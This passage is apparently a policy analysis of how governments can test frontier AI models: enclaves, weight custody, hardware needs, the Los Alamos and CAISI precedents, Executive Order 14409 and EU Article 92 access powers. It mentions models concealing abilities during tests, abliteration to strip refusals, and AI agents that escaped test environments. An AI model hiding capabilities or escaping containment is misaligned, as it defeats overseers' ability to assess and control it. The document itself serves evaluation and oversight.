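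The software surrounding an enclave can fail too. WhatsApp uses enclaves to process private messages with AI, and an outside audit of that service found 28 issues, eight high-severity. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), attackers could have used the serious ones to get around its privacy protections. Custom code for a one-off government test would probably get less scrutiny than WhatsApp's service.

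The vendors' position is reasonable for most cloud customers, who mainly worry about hackers on the internet. *TEE Anchor* notes that guarded data centres offer more resistance to physical attacks. But guards don't help if the enclave is supposed to keep out the building's owner. If the developer hosts the machine, the government's questions are exposed to the developer's engineers, and if an intelligence agency hosts it, the developer has to worry about agency staff with plenty of time and expertise.

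A guarded data centre run by a third party, where both sides can inspect the machine, would make more sense. Even then, the evidence doesn't yet justify relying on an enclave alone to protect a secret as dangerous as the hardest step in making a weapon. The remaining risk seems acceptable for an ordinary private benchmark, where a leak would mean writing new questions.

### An evaluator who wants to run unapproved code

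Suppose officials use an enclave to give a model 500 secret questions about chemical weapons, and it answers most of them well but does unexpectedly badly on one narrow topic. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may be concealing it. To find out, the officials want to examine its activations and fine-tune it on a few correct answers, a method that has restored concealed abilities in experiments, but the approved program can do neither.

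Officials can try new prompts immediately, but they have to ask the developer for anything else. The correct answers can stay hidden because they are data. The developer can tell from the request that officials suspect concealment, and may be able to infer from the code where they found it.

The developer could have good reasons to hesitate. Fine-tuning could make the model more dangerous, and any program that can read the weights could hide pieces of them in its results, even if it uses only harmless-looking functions. But the developer might also refuse because it fears an embarrassing finding, and officials would have trouble telling the real reason. If the developer launched the enclave, it could also switch it off.

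In a remote research environment, the officials might have an answer the same day, because the fine-tuning tools could already be there. But they probably couldn't use an environment operated by the developer, because their training examples are correct answers about chemical weapons.

Approving types of operation in advance is better than approving individual programs. The agreement could allow fine-tuning on a limited number of hidden examples and reading activations from any layer, but release only scores and the model's written answers. Officials could then write new code during the test, and the software would check that the code stayed within those limits. Fine-tuning and reading activations are well-known methods, so a careful agreement would have covered this case.

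Nobody can list every useful analysis in advance, so the agreement also needs a procedure for approving unlisted ones. The developer could have one working day to approve the code for each analysis or explain its refusal in writing. If the code is secret, an independent reviewer with a security clearance could examine it instead. Officials would need the right to report any refusal, so that readers do not mistake an incomplete investigation for one that found no problems.

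These terms would discourage unreasonable refusals but could not prevent them. Beers and Toner observe that in every use of OpenMined's system up to that point, the model's owner could reject any research question. They suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research.

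## Transferring the weights to a government facility

A government that runs its own copy of a model doesn't need the developer's approval for each new analysis. But it has to get the model working, and the developer has to trust officials with a file they could copy in minutes. Scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories already use an OpenAI model on a classified government supercomputer, so at least one developer has accepted that risk. The laboratories wanted the model for research, however, and a copy for testing has different requirements.

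### What has to move

Officials need inference software to load the weights onto the chips and compute each token. Developers of closed models often write their own and may be reluctant to share it. Officials also need the tokenizer, which splits text into the tokens that the model learned in training. Red Hat's instructions for running Mistral Large 3, an open-weight French model, specify the tokenizer, the format of the configuration file and the number of chips that share the model.

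Small settings can affect the results. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a test of a Chinese open-weight model, evaluators used the developer's recommended values for the randomness of answers, the maximum text length and several other settings. They also used a short prompt from the developer that fixed the format of answers to maths problems. Without this prompt, maths scores were 5–10% lower, so an evaluator who didn't know about it would have underestimated the model.

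Safety filters often run as separate programs, so officials who want to test the safeguards need those as well as the weights. Agent tests also require the software that lets the model use tools. Some tools, such as web search, won't work on an isolated network.

Know-how is probably the hardest part to transfer. If the model does badly, someone has to work out whether the model or the installation caused the problem. CAISI checked its installation of GLM-5.2 by reproducing the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. An unreleased model has no published scores, so the developer would have to supply its internal results or a set of prompts with the expected outputs.

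### Size, memory and transfer time

Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish their models' sizes, but an open model gives some idea of the scale. Mistral (2026) lists its Large 4 model at 1.05 trillion parameters. The weights take up 1.05 terabytes at one byte per parameter, or 2.1 terabytes in a more precise two-byte format.

Moving the smaller version over a link that carries r bits per second takes 8 × 1.05 × 10¹² / r seconds. That comes to:

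- 14 minutes at 10 gigabits per second
- 2 hours 20 minutes at 1 gigabit per second
- about 23 hours at 100 megabits per second

Real links are slower than this, and a classified network normally has no connection to the developer, so somebody would probably carry the weights in on a drive. Either way, copying the file would take little of the total transfer time.

Mistral Large 4 needs expensive equipment to run. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses four of them plus a shared one at each step. Activating only about 52 billion parameters at a time saves computation, but all the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

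The accelerators, the chips that do most of the computation, also have to store intermediate results for every token in a conversation. ApX's *Mistral Large 3* estimates this at 352 kilobytes per token for the previous model. The table assumes Large 4 needs the same amount and stores its weights at one byte per parameter. The memory sizes come from the cloud company Spheron.

| Server with eight accelerators | Total memory | Left after loading the weights | Conversations of 100,000 tokens that fit |
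|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (80 GB each) | 640 GB | The weights don't fit | – |
| H200 (141 GB each) | 1,128 GB | 78 GB | 2 |
| B200 (192 GB each) | 1,536 GB | 486 GB | 13 |

A single conversation that filled the model's million-token limit would need about 350 gigabytes, so it would fit only on the B200 server. Compressing the weights further would leave more room but might change how the model performs. CAISI chose a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because the developer seemed to serve that version to its own users.

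### One copy and a thousand long tests

One server is enough for question-and-answer tests, but long agent tests need far more computing power. CAISI (2026) allowed up to a million tokens for each cyber challenge when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens. The two counts aren't directly comparable because CAISI weights its tokens.

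If officials wanted 1,000 runs of 15.4 hours each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, doing them one at a time would take 642 days. To finish in the four days AISI had, they would need about 160 runs at once. If each run keeps 100,000 tokens in memory, that would take 13 of the B200 servers (104 accelerators) or 81 of the H200 servers (648 accelerators). These figures are optimistic because they assume that runs on the same server don't slow one another down.

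Even if a government owns enough hardware, its evaluators could have trouble getting time on it. Venado, the supercomputer at Los Alamos that runs OpenAI's model, has 2,560 chips with AI accelerators. But scientists at three laboratories share it, and Los Alamos's computing director told a reporter that demand for the model was immediately overwhelming. Evaluators who used a government machine to avoid a developer's rate limits could still have to wait behind weapons scientists.

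### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its o-series reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer. The Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it.

OpenAI's model weights arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory in May. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a company representative brought them in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed security. Researchers first used the model for a wide range of science. By late August the laboratory had moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network, where it said the machine was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

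This is good evidence that a major developer will allow its weights to be stored on a government machine with no internet connection. The government probably has at least shared custody of them under the test used earlier, which depends on who can copy the weights or switch off the machine. The briefcases protected the weights during transport but not after installation.

The case is much less informative about testing. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three laboratories, listed purposes such as studying how plutonium ages (NNSA, 2025). It also mentioned guardrails against biological threats, which is closer to safety work, but it described the installation as a tool for national security research. Its announcement doesn't cover whether the laboratory may retrain the model, record its internal states or keep the copy indefinitely.

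The timing would also have been a problem for a pre-release test. The delivery came about four months after the announcement, and it took another three months for the model to be in classified use. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time NNSA announced that Venado was running the company's latest o-series models. A second transfer would presumably be faster, since the laboratory now has the procedures and some experience.

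Vox reports that moving Venado cut off several unclassified research projects, which was a big reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive work. Evaluators may likewise need separate machines for classified and unclassified tests.

### Classified clouds and nuclear testing

Some agencies use models on commercial clouds instead. Sandia National Laboratories set up its own instance of ChatGPT in a separate part of Microsoft's Azure cloud so that employees could ask sensitive but unclassified questions, according to its *SandiaAI chat*. In 2024 Microsoft said it had put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, and in 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude models for customers who work in classified environments.

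A company can offer a model on a classified network without giving the agency the weights, as in the earlier example of an accredited cloud. The phrase "available on a classified network" therefore does not show who holds them.

Nuclear-risk testing is a closer precedent because the purpose was evaluation. Anthropic has said it deployed a version of Claude in a top-secret environment so that NNSA could test whether the model increased nuclear risks. Anthropic and NNSA later developed a classifier, a program meant to separate dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about, for example, nuclear power or medicine. So a classified test can lead to a safeguard that a company uses outside the classified network. But as with the cloud services, outsiders can't tell from the word "deployed" who controlled the weights.

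### Government tests of open-weight models

CAISI's tests of Chinese models are the clearest public example of what a government can do with its own copy of a model. The agency downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a public model library, and ran it on its "own cloud-based servers" instead of using the developer's API. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* describes the same approach in another CAISI test, published in September 2025.

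Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's report on it is dated 8 July. A government team could therefore install a model, check it and test its cyber skills, software engineering, safeguards and more in about three weeks. GLM-5.2 was also fairly close to the frontier, since CAISI rated its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier.

Hosting these models also let CAISI test them on private questions without sending those questions to a Chinese company. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose and reported, DeepSeek V4 looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's own set, which included non-public tests, it trailed US models by about eight months. The choice of tests probably explains most of the difference.

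A closed model may be harder for a government agency to run than an open one. Developers of open models publish settings and compatible software so that others can run them, and CAISI's experience shows that an agency can host a large model when the developer has already done this work. A closed model may depend on software that only a few engineers understand.

### A copy for use and a copy for evaluation

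Los Alamos and CAISI each ran a model on machines they controlled, but for different purposes. An agency that uses a model for everyday work needs a stable, released version that many employees can use. Evaluators want the version the developer is about to release, ideally with a reduced-safeguard version for comparison, and may also want older checkpoints. They need permission to attack the model, change it and record how it behaves, and they may need all of this for only a few weeks.

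A copy supplied for use could be nearly worthless for testing if the contract forbids attempts to get around its safeguards or retrain it. It would also arrive too late for officials to warn anyone before the public release. They could still use it to try out new tests or check how the model behaves in their own systems.

An evaluation copy is poorly suited to daily work because its missing safeguards make it dangerous to share widely. An agency might still want to use it that way, especially if it wants a model that refuses nothing, so the agreement should state which purpose it covers. A developer that supplies copies for both purposes should send the reduced-safeguard version only to a small evaluation team on separate machines.

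### Do secret questions require government custody?

Evaluators keep some test questions private only to keep the test fair. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US testing centre. Scale's policy head said the data had to be new to every model, because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. A leak would make DualChem less useful, but Scale and the centre could write new questions. Scale has already run it on roughly 30 frontier models, probably including some on developers' own servers.

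A detailed classified question about a nuclear weapon can reveal how the weapon works, and writing a new test does not make that information secret again. The model's answers can reveal such information too. Under US law, information about the design of nuclear weapons is generally classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a model answered correctly, the transcript and any log containing it might be classified.

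Such a test needs a classified environment and staff with security clearances, but the government does not strictly have to own the computers. Defence companies handle secret material in their own accredited buildings, and a contractor operates Los Alamos, a government laboratory. A developer could in principle run the model in an accredited building with cleared engineers, or use a classified cloud.

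Government custody matters more if officials want to hide the questions even from the developer's cleared engineers. A clearance makes those engineers less likely to leak the questions, but they would still learn which weaknesses the government is looking for. Custody also matters more if officials fear that the developer will end the test early. If neither worry is serious, an accredited machine seems to be enough.

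A government that asks only for a secure place to run a test could end up with long-term custody of the weights. A drive that has held secret material normally can't go back to an ordinary office, so a developer that installs weights on a classified government network may never recover them.

### The argument for government custody

The case for giving a government its own copy goes roughly like this:

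1. When a test runs on government machines, the developer can't watch it, slow it down or withdraw the model.
2. Officials who have the weights can use any method of testing, including fine-tuning and changes to activations.
3. Secret questions and answers stay on the government's own network.
4. No other arrangement offers all of these advantages.

Therefore a government should have custody of the models that it most needs to test.

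The first premise is mostly right about a test already under way. If the NSA had been running its own copy of Mythos 5, Anthropic could not have cut off access during its dispute with the administration. But the developer can still decline to supply the next model, and old copies quickly become less informative. An agency that had only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had little warning of GPT-6.2 Astra's success on the Zero Energy range.

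Old copies have some value. Officials can run a new test on last year's model to see whether a jump in scores reflects a better model or an easier test, and they can re-examine a model after an incident. A developer could also agree by contract to hand over each new model before release. But the agency would then depend on the developer again for the models that matter most, unless a law compelled the handover, as some bills would.

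The second premise is technically true, but CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 suggests that officials won't necessarily use the freedom. CAISI had the weights and knew about abliteration, a method of editing a model to remove its refusals, but it tested every model with its trained refusals intact. CAISI acknowledged that its safeguard results therefore measured only how easily people could misuse the model through prompting. It accessed the American models through APIs, with the outer filters off for the capability tests, and ran much the same black-box tests on all the models. That was reasonable for comparing them, but the published report shows no deeper examination of GLM-5.2, even though CAISI had its weights.

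Critics of custody can also point to the lack of tools and specialists discussed earlier. Supporters can reasonably reply that officials can practise on open-weight models without anyone's permission. NIST also says that evaluators from across the government may take part in CAISI's tests, so CAISI doesn't have to employ every specialist itself. These arguments are more convincing over several years than for a model planned for release next month. Specialists in model internals are scarce, and those with security clearances must be scarcer.

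Secrecy is the strongest reason to transfer the weights. Officials could even fine-tune the model on correct answers to classified questions, which they could hardly do on a developer's ordinary servers. They would still have to share some information, because a developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about. The nuclear classifier suggests that the two sides can share enough to build a safeguard without publishing the secrets behind it.

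Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how many of custody's advantages officials need at once. An enclave, or an accredited machine that the developer operates, can provide some of them. Officials need custody if they want to change their methods freely and keep the whole investigation secret while also preventing the developer from stopping a test.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow without some comparison of the drawbacks. A government copy gives thieves a second target and officials a tool they could use for other purposes. If the model can find flaws in highly secure networks, the copy would be as useful for attacking an enemy's network as for testing the model, and a version without safeguards would be even more convenient. Companies have reason to worry about this, since Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out publicly in early 2026 over the limits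 on military use of Claude.

Governments can reply that they already protect dangerous information and that an agreement could forbid using the weights for anything but testing. That may satisfy a company that trusts the agency, but the company could not check what happens on a classified network. It would help if a testing team with no operational duties held the weights and an inspector with a clearance could examine the logs.

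On balance, the argument supports government custody of the weights for a fairly small group of tests, mainly those that combine classified questions with fine-tuning or other changes to the model. The argument seems weak for a test like Zero Energy, which needed neither classified questions nor changes to the model.

### Conditions on a transfer

A developer could reduce the risks by attaching conditions to the copy. It might deliver a sealed server with the weights on encrypted drives and a tamper-evident case. However, security officers normally want to inspect equipment before it joins a classified network. The two sides could inspect the server together and then seal it, though the seal would only reveal tampering if the developer could return to check it. A single eight-accelerator B200 server would be large enough to run a model the size of Mistral Large 4, but far too small for a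 thousand long tests.

The agreement could set a time limit, after which the software stops working. A date check is weak protection on an isolated machine, because the operator controls the clock. A security chip that counts hours of use would be harder to bypass. The limit should leave time to repeat a faulty test, and the developer shouldn't be able to shorten it. Otherwise the government would lose the main benefit of custody.

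With two-party keys, neither side can unlock the stored weights alone. If the key is a bit string K, the developer generates a random string A of the same length and computes B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. The developer keeps A, gives B to the government and destroys K. Neither A nor B alone reveals anything about K, but combining them restores it, because A ⊕ B = K.

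Splitting the decryption key controls when a test can start. It protects the weights much less once the server is running, because they are then decrypted in memory and an administrator could copy them unless the hardware prevents it. Restarts are a problem for the government, because if the server needs the developer's half of the key after every power cut, the developer can end the test by withholding it. A third party that both sides trust could hold the developer's half until the agreed period ends.

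At the end of the test, officials could certify that they had deleted the copy. Destroying the drives in front of a cleared representative of the developer would probably be most convincing, since drives with secret material on them usually can't leave the building anyway. A certificate can show what happened to the listed drives, but it can't prove that nobody made another copy. Backup systems may have saved the weights automatically, and every fully fine-tuned version is another copy of the model. Ten such versions of Mistral Large 4 would add 10.5 terabytes. The parties would therefore need to keep an inventory from the first day.

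Deletion also leaves the government without older models it might want for later comparisons. The two sides could instead keep one encrypted copy and each hold half of a new key. The developer could then veto reopening the copy, but only for a model it had already replaced.

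## What laws and agreements provide

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or Britain requires developers to routinely send their models' weights to a government. EU law comes closest, because it lets the European Commission demand access to a particular model's weights, though the Commission has not publicly done so. US officials have weaker legal powers, but they have much more experience because companies have voluntarily let them test models.

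### CAISI's agreements with developers

The US testing centre, CAISI, relies on agreements with individual companies. In the first agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier company. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It said CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

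NIST's announcement only outlines the terms. According to the announcement, developers "frequently" supply model versions with reduced safeguards, which sounds like a common practice and may not be a fixed duty. The agreements also "support" classified testing, which suggests that they permit it but not that they require it. The announcement neither mentions nor rules out enclaves or work at the developer's offices.

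NIST added that the agreements were flexible enough to respond quickly to advances in AI. Perhaps CAISI and the company choose the arrangement separately for each test, which would be practical because a set of biology questions and a classified cyber test need different set-ups. But outsiders could then learn little from a signed agreement about the access CAISI will get to the company's next model. The announcement also gives no indication that CAISI could penalise a company for declining a test.

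### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under the framework, according to the White House text, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners
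- help the government choose those partners

The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public can use the model. The administration had earlier considered a 90-day review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

The order doesn't specify a form of access, and the word "weights" doesn't appear in it. An API key, a desk at the company, an enclave or a drive containing the weights could each meet its terms.

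The protections attached to the access cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The rules on insider risk are weak evidence that the access could include model weights, since they would matter most if government staff could copy something that valuable. But they would also make sense for query access, because an employee could misuse an account for a model that is good at hacking. The legal commentary in Mondaq predicted that officials would settle the details later, including the safeguards for weights.

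The reference to "use" could help a developer limit the government to testing. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to agency staff.

A developer would be wise to write any limits on the government's use of its model into a contract, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the US government (Section 5). If an official leaked a model's weights, the developer could not sue under the order alone, although other laws might help.

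Participation is formally voluntary, but Mondaq suggests that it may be close to mandatory in practice, partly because staying out could damage a company's reputation.

OpenAI's weights took about four months to reach Los Alamos, so 30 days is a short time to set up a new arrangement. If officials want custody of a closed model for a 30-day test, they should probably install the developer's software in advance and practise with an older model.

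### The unpublished framework

The terms missing from the order should be in the framework, which the White House said it had finished at the start of August. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so at least three developers know more about the terms than the public does.

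The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no later publication was known by early December. Neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or disclose that it took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His comment suggests that the reviews are happening but doesn't reveal how officials accessed the model.

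Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact cyber threshold could try to train a model to score just below it. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials could keep their tests classified and still publish the conditions that trigger a review. She points out that export-control rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption.

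The case for publishing the terms on hosting and custody seems even stronger. Knowing that officials use an API, or that they must delete any weights after 30 days, would not let anyone work out the test questions. Revealing where a government keeps its copies of the weights might help a thief, but the framework could set out general rules without giving locations.

### The White House accord

Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). The companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, commission independent outside assessments, and create board committees to receive the audit reports.

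CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration and the companies met on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls. They also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

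These milestones don't determine what an auditor may see. One auditor might work at the company's offices with wide access, as METR does at Anthropic, while another might receive only documents. The reported terms also don't give CAISI or the NSA access to any model. A company could argue that its auditor makes a government test unnecessary, but that argument would be weak for classified tests, which most private auditors couldn't run.

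### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the voluntary system with a legal requirement. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced one such proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It covers AI systems whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced, the bill would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers to take part. On request, they would have to give the energy secretary materials that could include the system's code, training data, weights and architectural details.

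A developer that refused could not deploy the system commercially and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, or $365 million for a full year. A large developer could perhaps afford that, so the ban on deployment is probably the stronger threat.

The bill goes further towards government custody than any law or agreement now in force in the United States. Developers would have to "provide" what the secretary requested, which suggests the department would receive its own copy of any weights requested. The secretary could still decide query access was enough for a particular test. The Energy Department has some relevant experience from hosting OpenAI's model at Los Alamos.

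The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The Congressional Research Service mentions two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers security testing of frontier models, and De Mooy adds that it provides for independent audits. A company could meet a general duty to test or audit while keeping its model on its own servers, so these proposals would affect custody only if they also specified who receives the model.

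### The EU's power to demand access

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model on two grounds. It can check whether the provider complies with the AI Act if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In either case, the Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

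The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Together, the two texts create roughly this procedure:

1. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue about the provider's internal tests and safeguards.
2. It consults the AI Board, which represents the member states.
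3. The Commission adopts a decision explaining why it wants access and by what technical means. The decision also sets a deadline and warns of the fines for refusal.
4. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It has to consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, and they must declare their interests and protect confidential information. The provider can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.
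5. The provider gives access by the deadline. It must make sure that no technical or other constraint seriously impedes the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access. The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Because the percentage is based on the previous year's turnover, the maximum is a smaller share of current income for a fast-growing company. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

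Some developers might prefer a fine to opening their most valuable secrets to a regulator, but they would find it harder to give up the European market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

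### Whether "source code" includes the weights

Source code, in the ordinary sense, consists of instructions that people write and read, so it doesn't include a model's weights. A provider could therefore hand over all the source code for running a model without revealing its weights.

Article 92 mentions source code only as an example of "further appropriate technical means". The implementing regulation gives more examples, including access to the weights, to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and to the system's state during use, which evaluators could inspect and modify. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) welcomed this list when a draft appeared in March, partly because it would reduce the risk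 of long legal battles over access.

A provider could still go to court. An implementing regulation can fill in the details of the Act but cannot create new powers, and the provider could argue that lawmakers would have named something as sensitive as the weights if they had meant to include them. The Commission could reply that source code is highly sensitive too and that the word "including" leaves room for other examples. The Commission seems to have the better argument, though no court has ruled on the question.

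Access to the weights also need not mean receiving a copy of them. The regulation doesn't specify who would hold a copy, and several of its provisions, such as access to the hosting infrastructure and the power to set minimum speeds for the service, would make little sense if the model ran on the Commission's own machines. The general rules for sending material to the Commission require digital transmission with an electronic signature and allow hand delivery only in exceptional circumstances. Their drafters seem to have had documents in mind rather than the secure transport of model weights.

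The access must also be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. If the Commission wanted its own copy of the model, it would probably have to explain why its experts could not run the same analysis on the provider's servers. The provider's interference with an earlier test might be a good reason. Without such a reason, the provider could challenge a demand for a copy more easily than a demand for deep access.

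The regulation would still fix some weaknesses of query access. The Commission could require a provider to supply enough capacity for twelve simultaneous runs, which would use about 950,000 tokens a minute at the median rate of GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range. It could also require the provider to disable any logs that would record the test, but, as with no-retention terms, it would have trouble confirming compliance.

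Uuk had also asked for explicit access to versions without safety measures and for evaluation periods that match a model's complexity, but the final text includes neither. The Commission could instead rely on the ban on constraints that seriously impede an evaluation, which would seem to cover a model's refusals if they prevented experts from measuring its abilities. The final text did add the declarations of interest that Uuk had found missing from the draft.

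Neither Article 92 nor the regulation expressly settles whether the Commission can demand access to a model before it reaches the European market. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission should have some warning. But the evaluation procedure seems better suited to investigating a particular concern than to testing every new model in the weeks before release.

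### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Until then, it depended on offers such as OpenAI's to give it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The European Commission first used its new powers under the EU AI Act in late August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It sent leading developers formal requests for information about their security, their use of outside evaluators and their monitoring of released models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a second set of requests, to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data.

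On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

All of these were requests for information. By early December, no Article 92 request for access to a model had become public. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said enforcement always starts with information requests but investigations are also possible, as quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

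The November questions could help the AI Office justify an evaluation. The office can test a model to check its provider's compliance only after showing that the information it already holds is insufficient. Virkkunen has already said the Commission lacks a full picture of the incidents and learned of some from the press. If the companies' answers don't improve that picture, the office will have a stronger case for demanding access.

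The AI Office may still prefer dialogue to formal action. The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. The AI Office's capacity is also limited. Agence Europe reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. AISI has far more technical staff than that but no comparable powers.

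### Britain's AISI

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, and that only legislation could change that. The institute can therefore negotiate any of the four arrangements but cannot require one. In autumn 2026 it lost early access to new US models for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold them back.

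In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government promised to seek legislation on developers of the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. When Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026, AISI still depended on the companies' goodwill.

Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a separate bill in March 2025 to create an AI Authority. The bill would lead to rules requiring businesses that develop or use AI to let accredited third parties audit their systems, but it would not give AISI direct access. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

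Kyle's plan might also have changed less than it seemed likely to, because a law that makes an agreement binding guarantees only what the agreement already contains. If a company had promised a week of query access, AISI would be sure of only that week. To secure deeper access, Parliament would have to specify it in law or give AISI a power like the Commission's to choose it case by case. The UK would also need some leverage over companies whose models and staff are mostly in the United States, perhaps by making access a condition of selling a model in Britain.

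### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Legal force | Form of access | Custody of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | Voluntary, with no announced penalty for declining a test | Tests before and after release, often with reduced safeguards; classified testing possible | Not stated publicly |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary for developers | Unspecified, for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Not addressed |
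| US framework of August 2026 | Voluntary | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Assessment by outside auditors; no government access in the reported terms | No transfer to the government in the reported terms |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A bill; binding if passed | Whatever the energy secretary requests, possibly including code, training data and weights | The Energy Department could receive a copy |
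| EU AI Act, Article 92, and Regulation 2026/1755 | Binding, with fines for refusal | Whatever suits the evaluation, from an API to the weights and hosting infrastructure | Left open; the text fits best with a model that stays with the provider |
| AISI's access in Britain | No power to compel | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to |

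## Security of the weights, the test material and outside systems

Testing a frontier model carries three security risks. The developer's weights and other trade secrets could leak, as could the government's secret test material. The model could also reach the systems of people and companies unconnected to the test, as several models did in 2026. An arrangement that reduces one of these risks can increase another.

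### RUSI's seven risks

In a RUSI study, Hurel and colleagues drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to identify seven risks that arise when a developer lets outsiders test a closed model. They then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, and a low rating means that the access helps only indirectly. The table covers the four kinds of access most relevant here, with a dash where they gave no rating.

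| Risk | What happens | Queries | Reading internals | Changing internals | Access to the computing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one | Low | Medium | – | Low |
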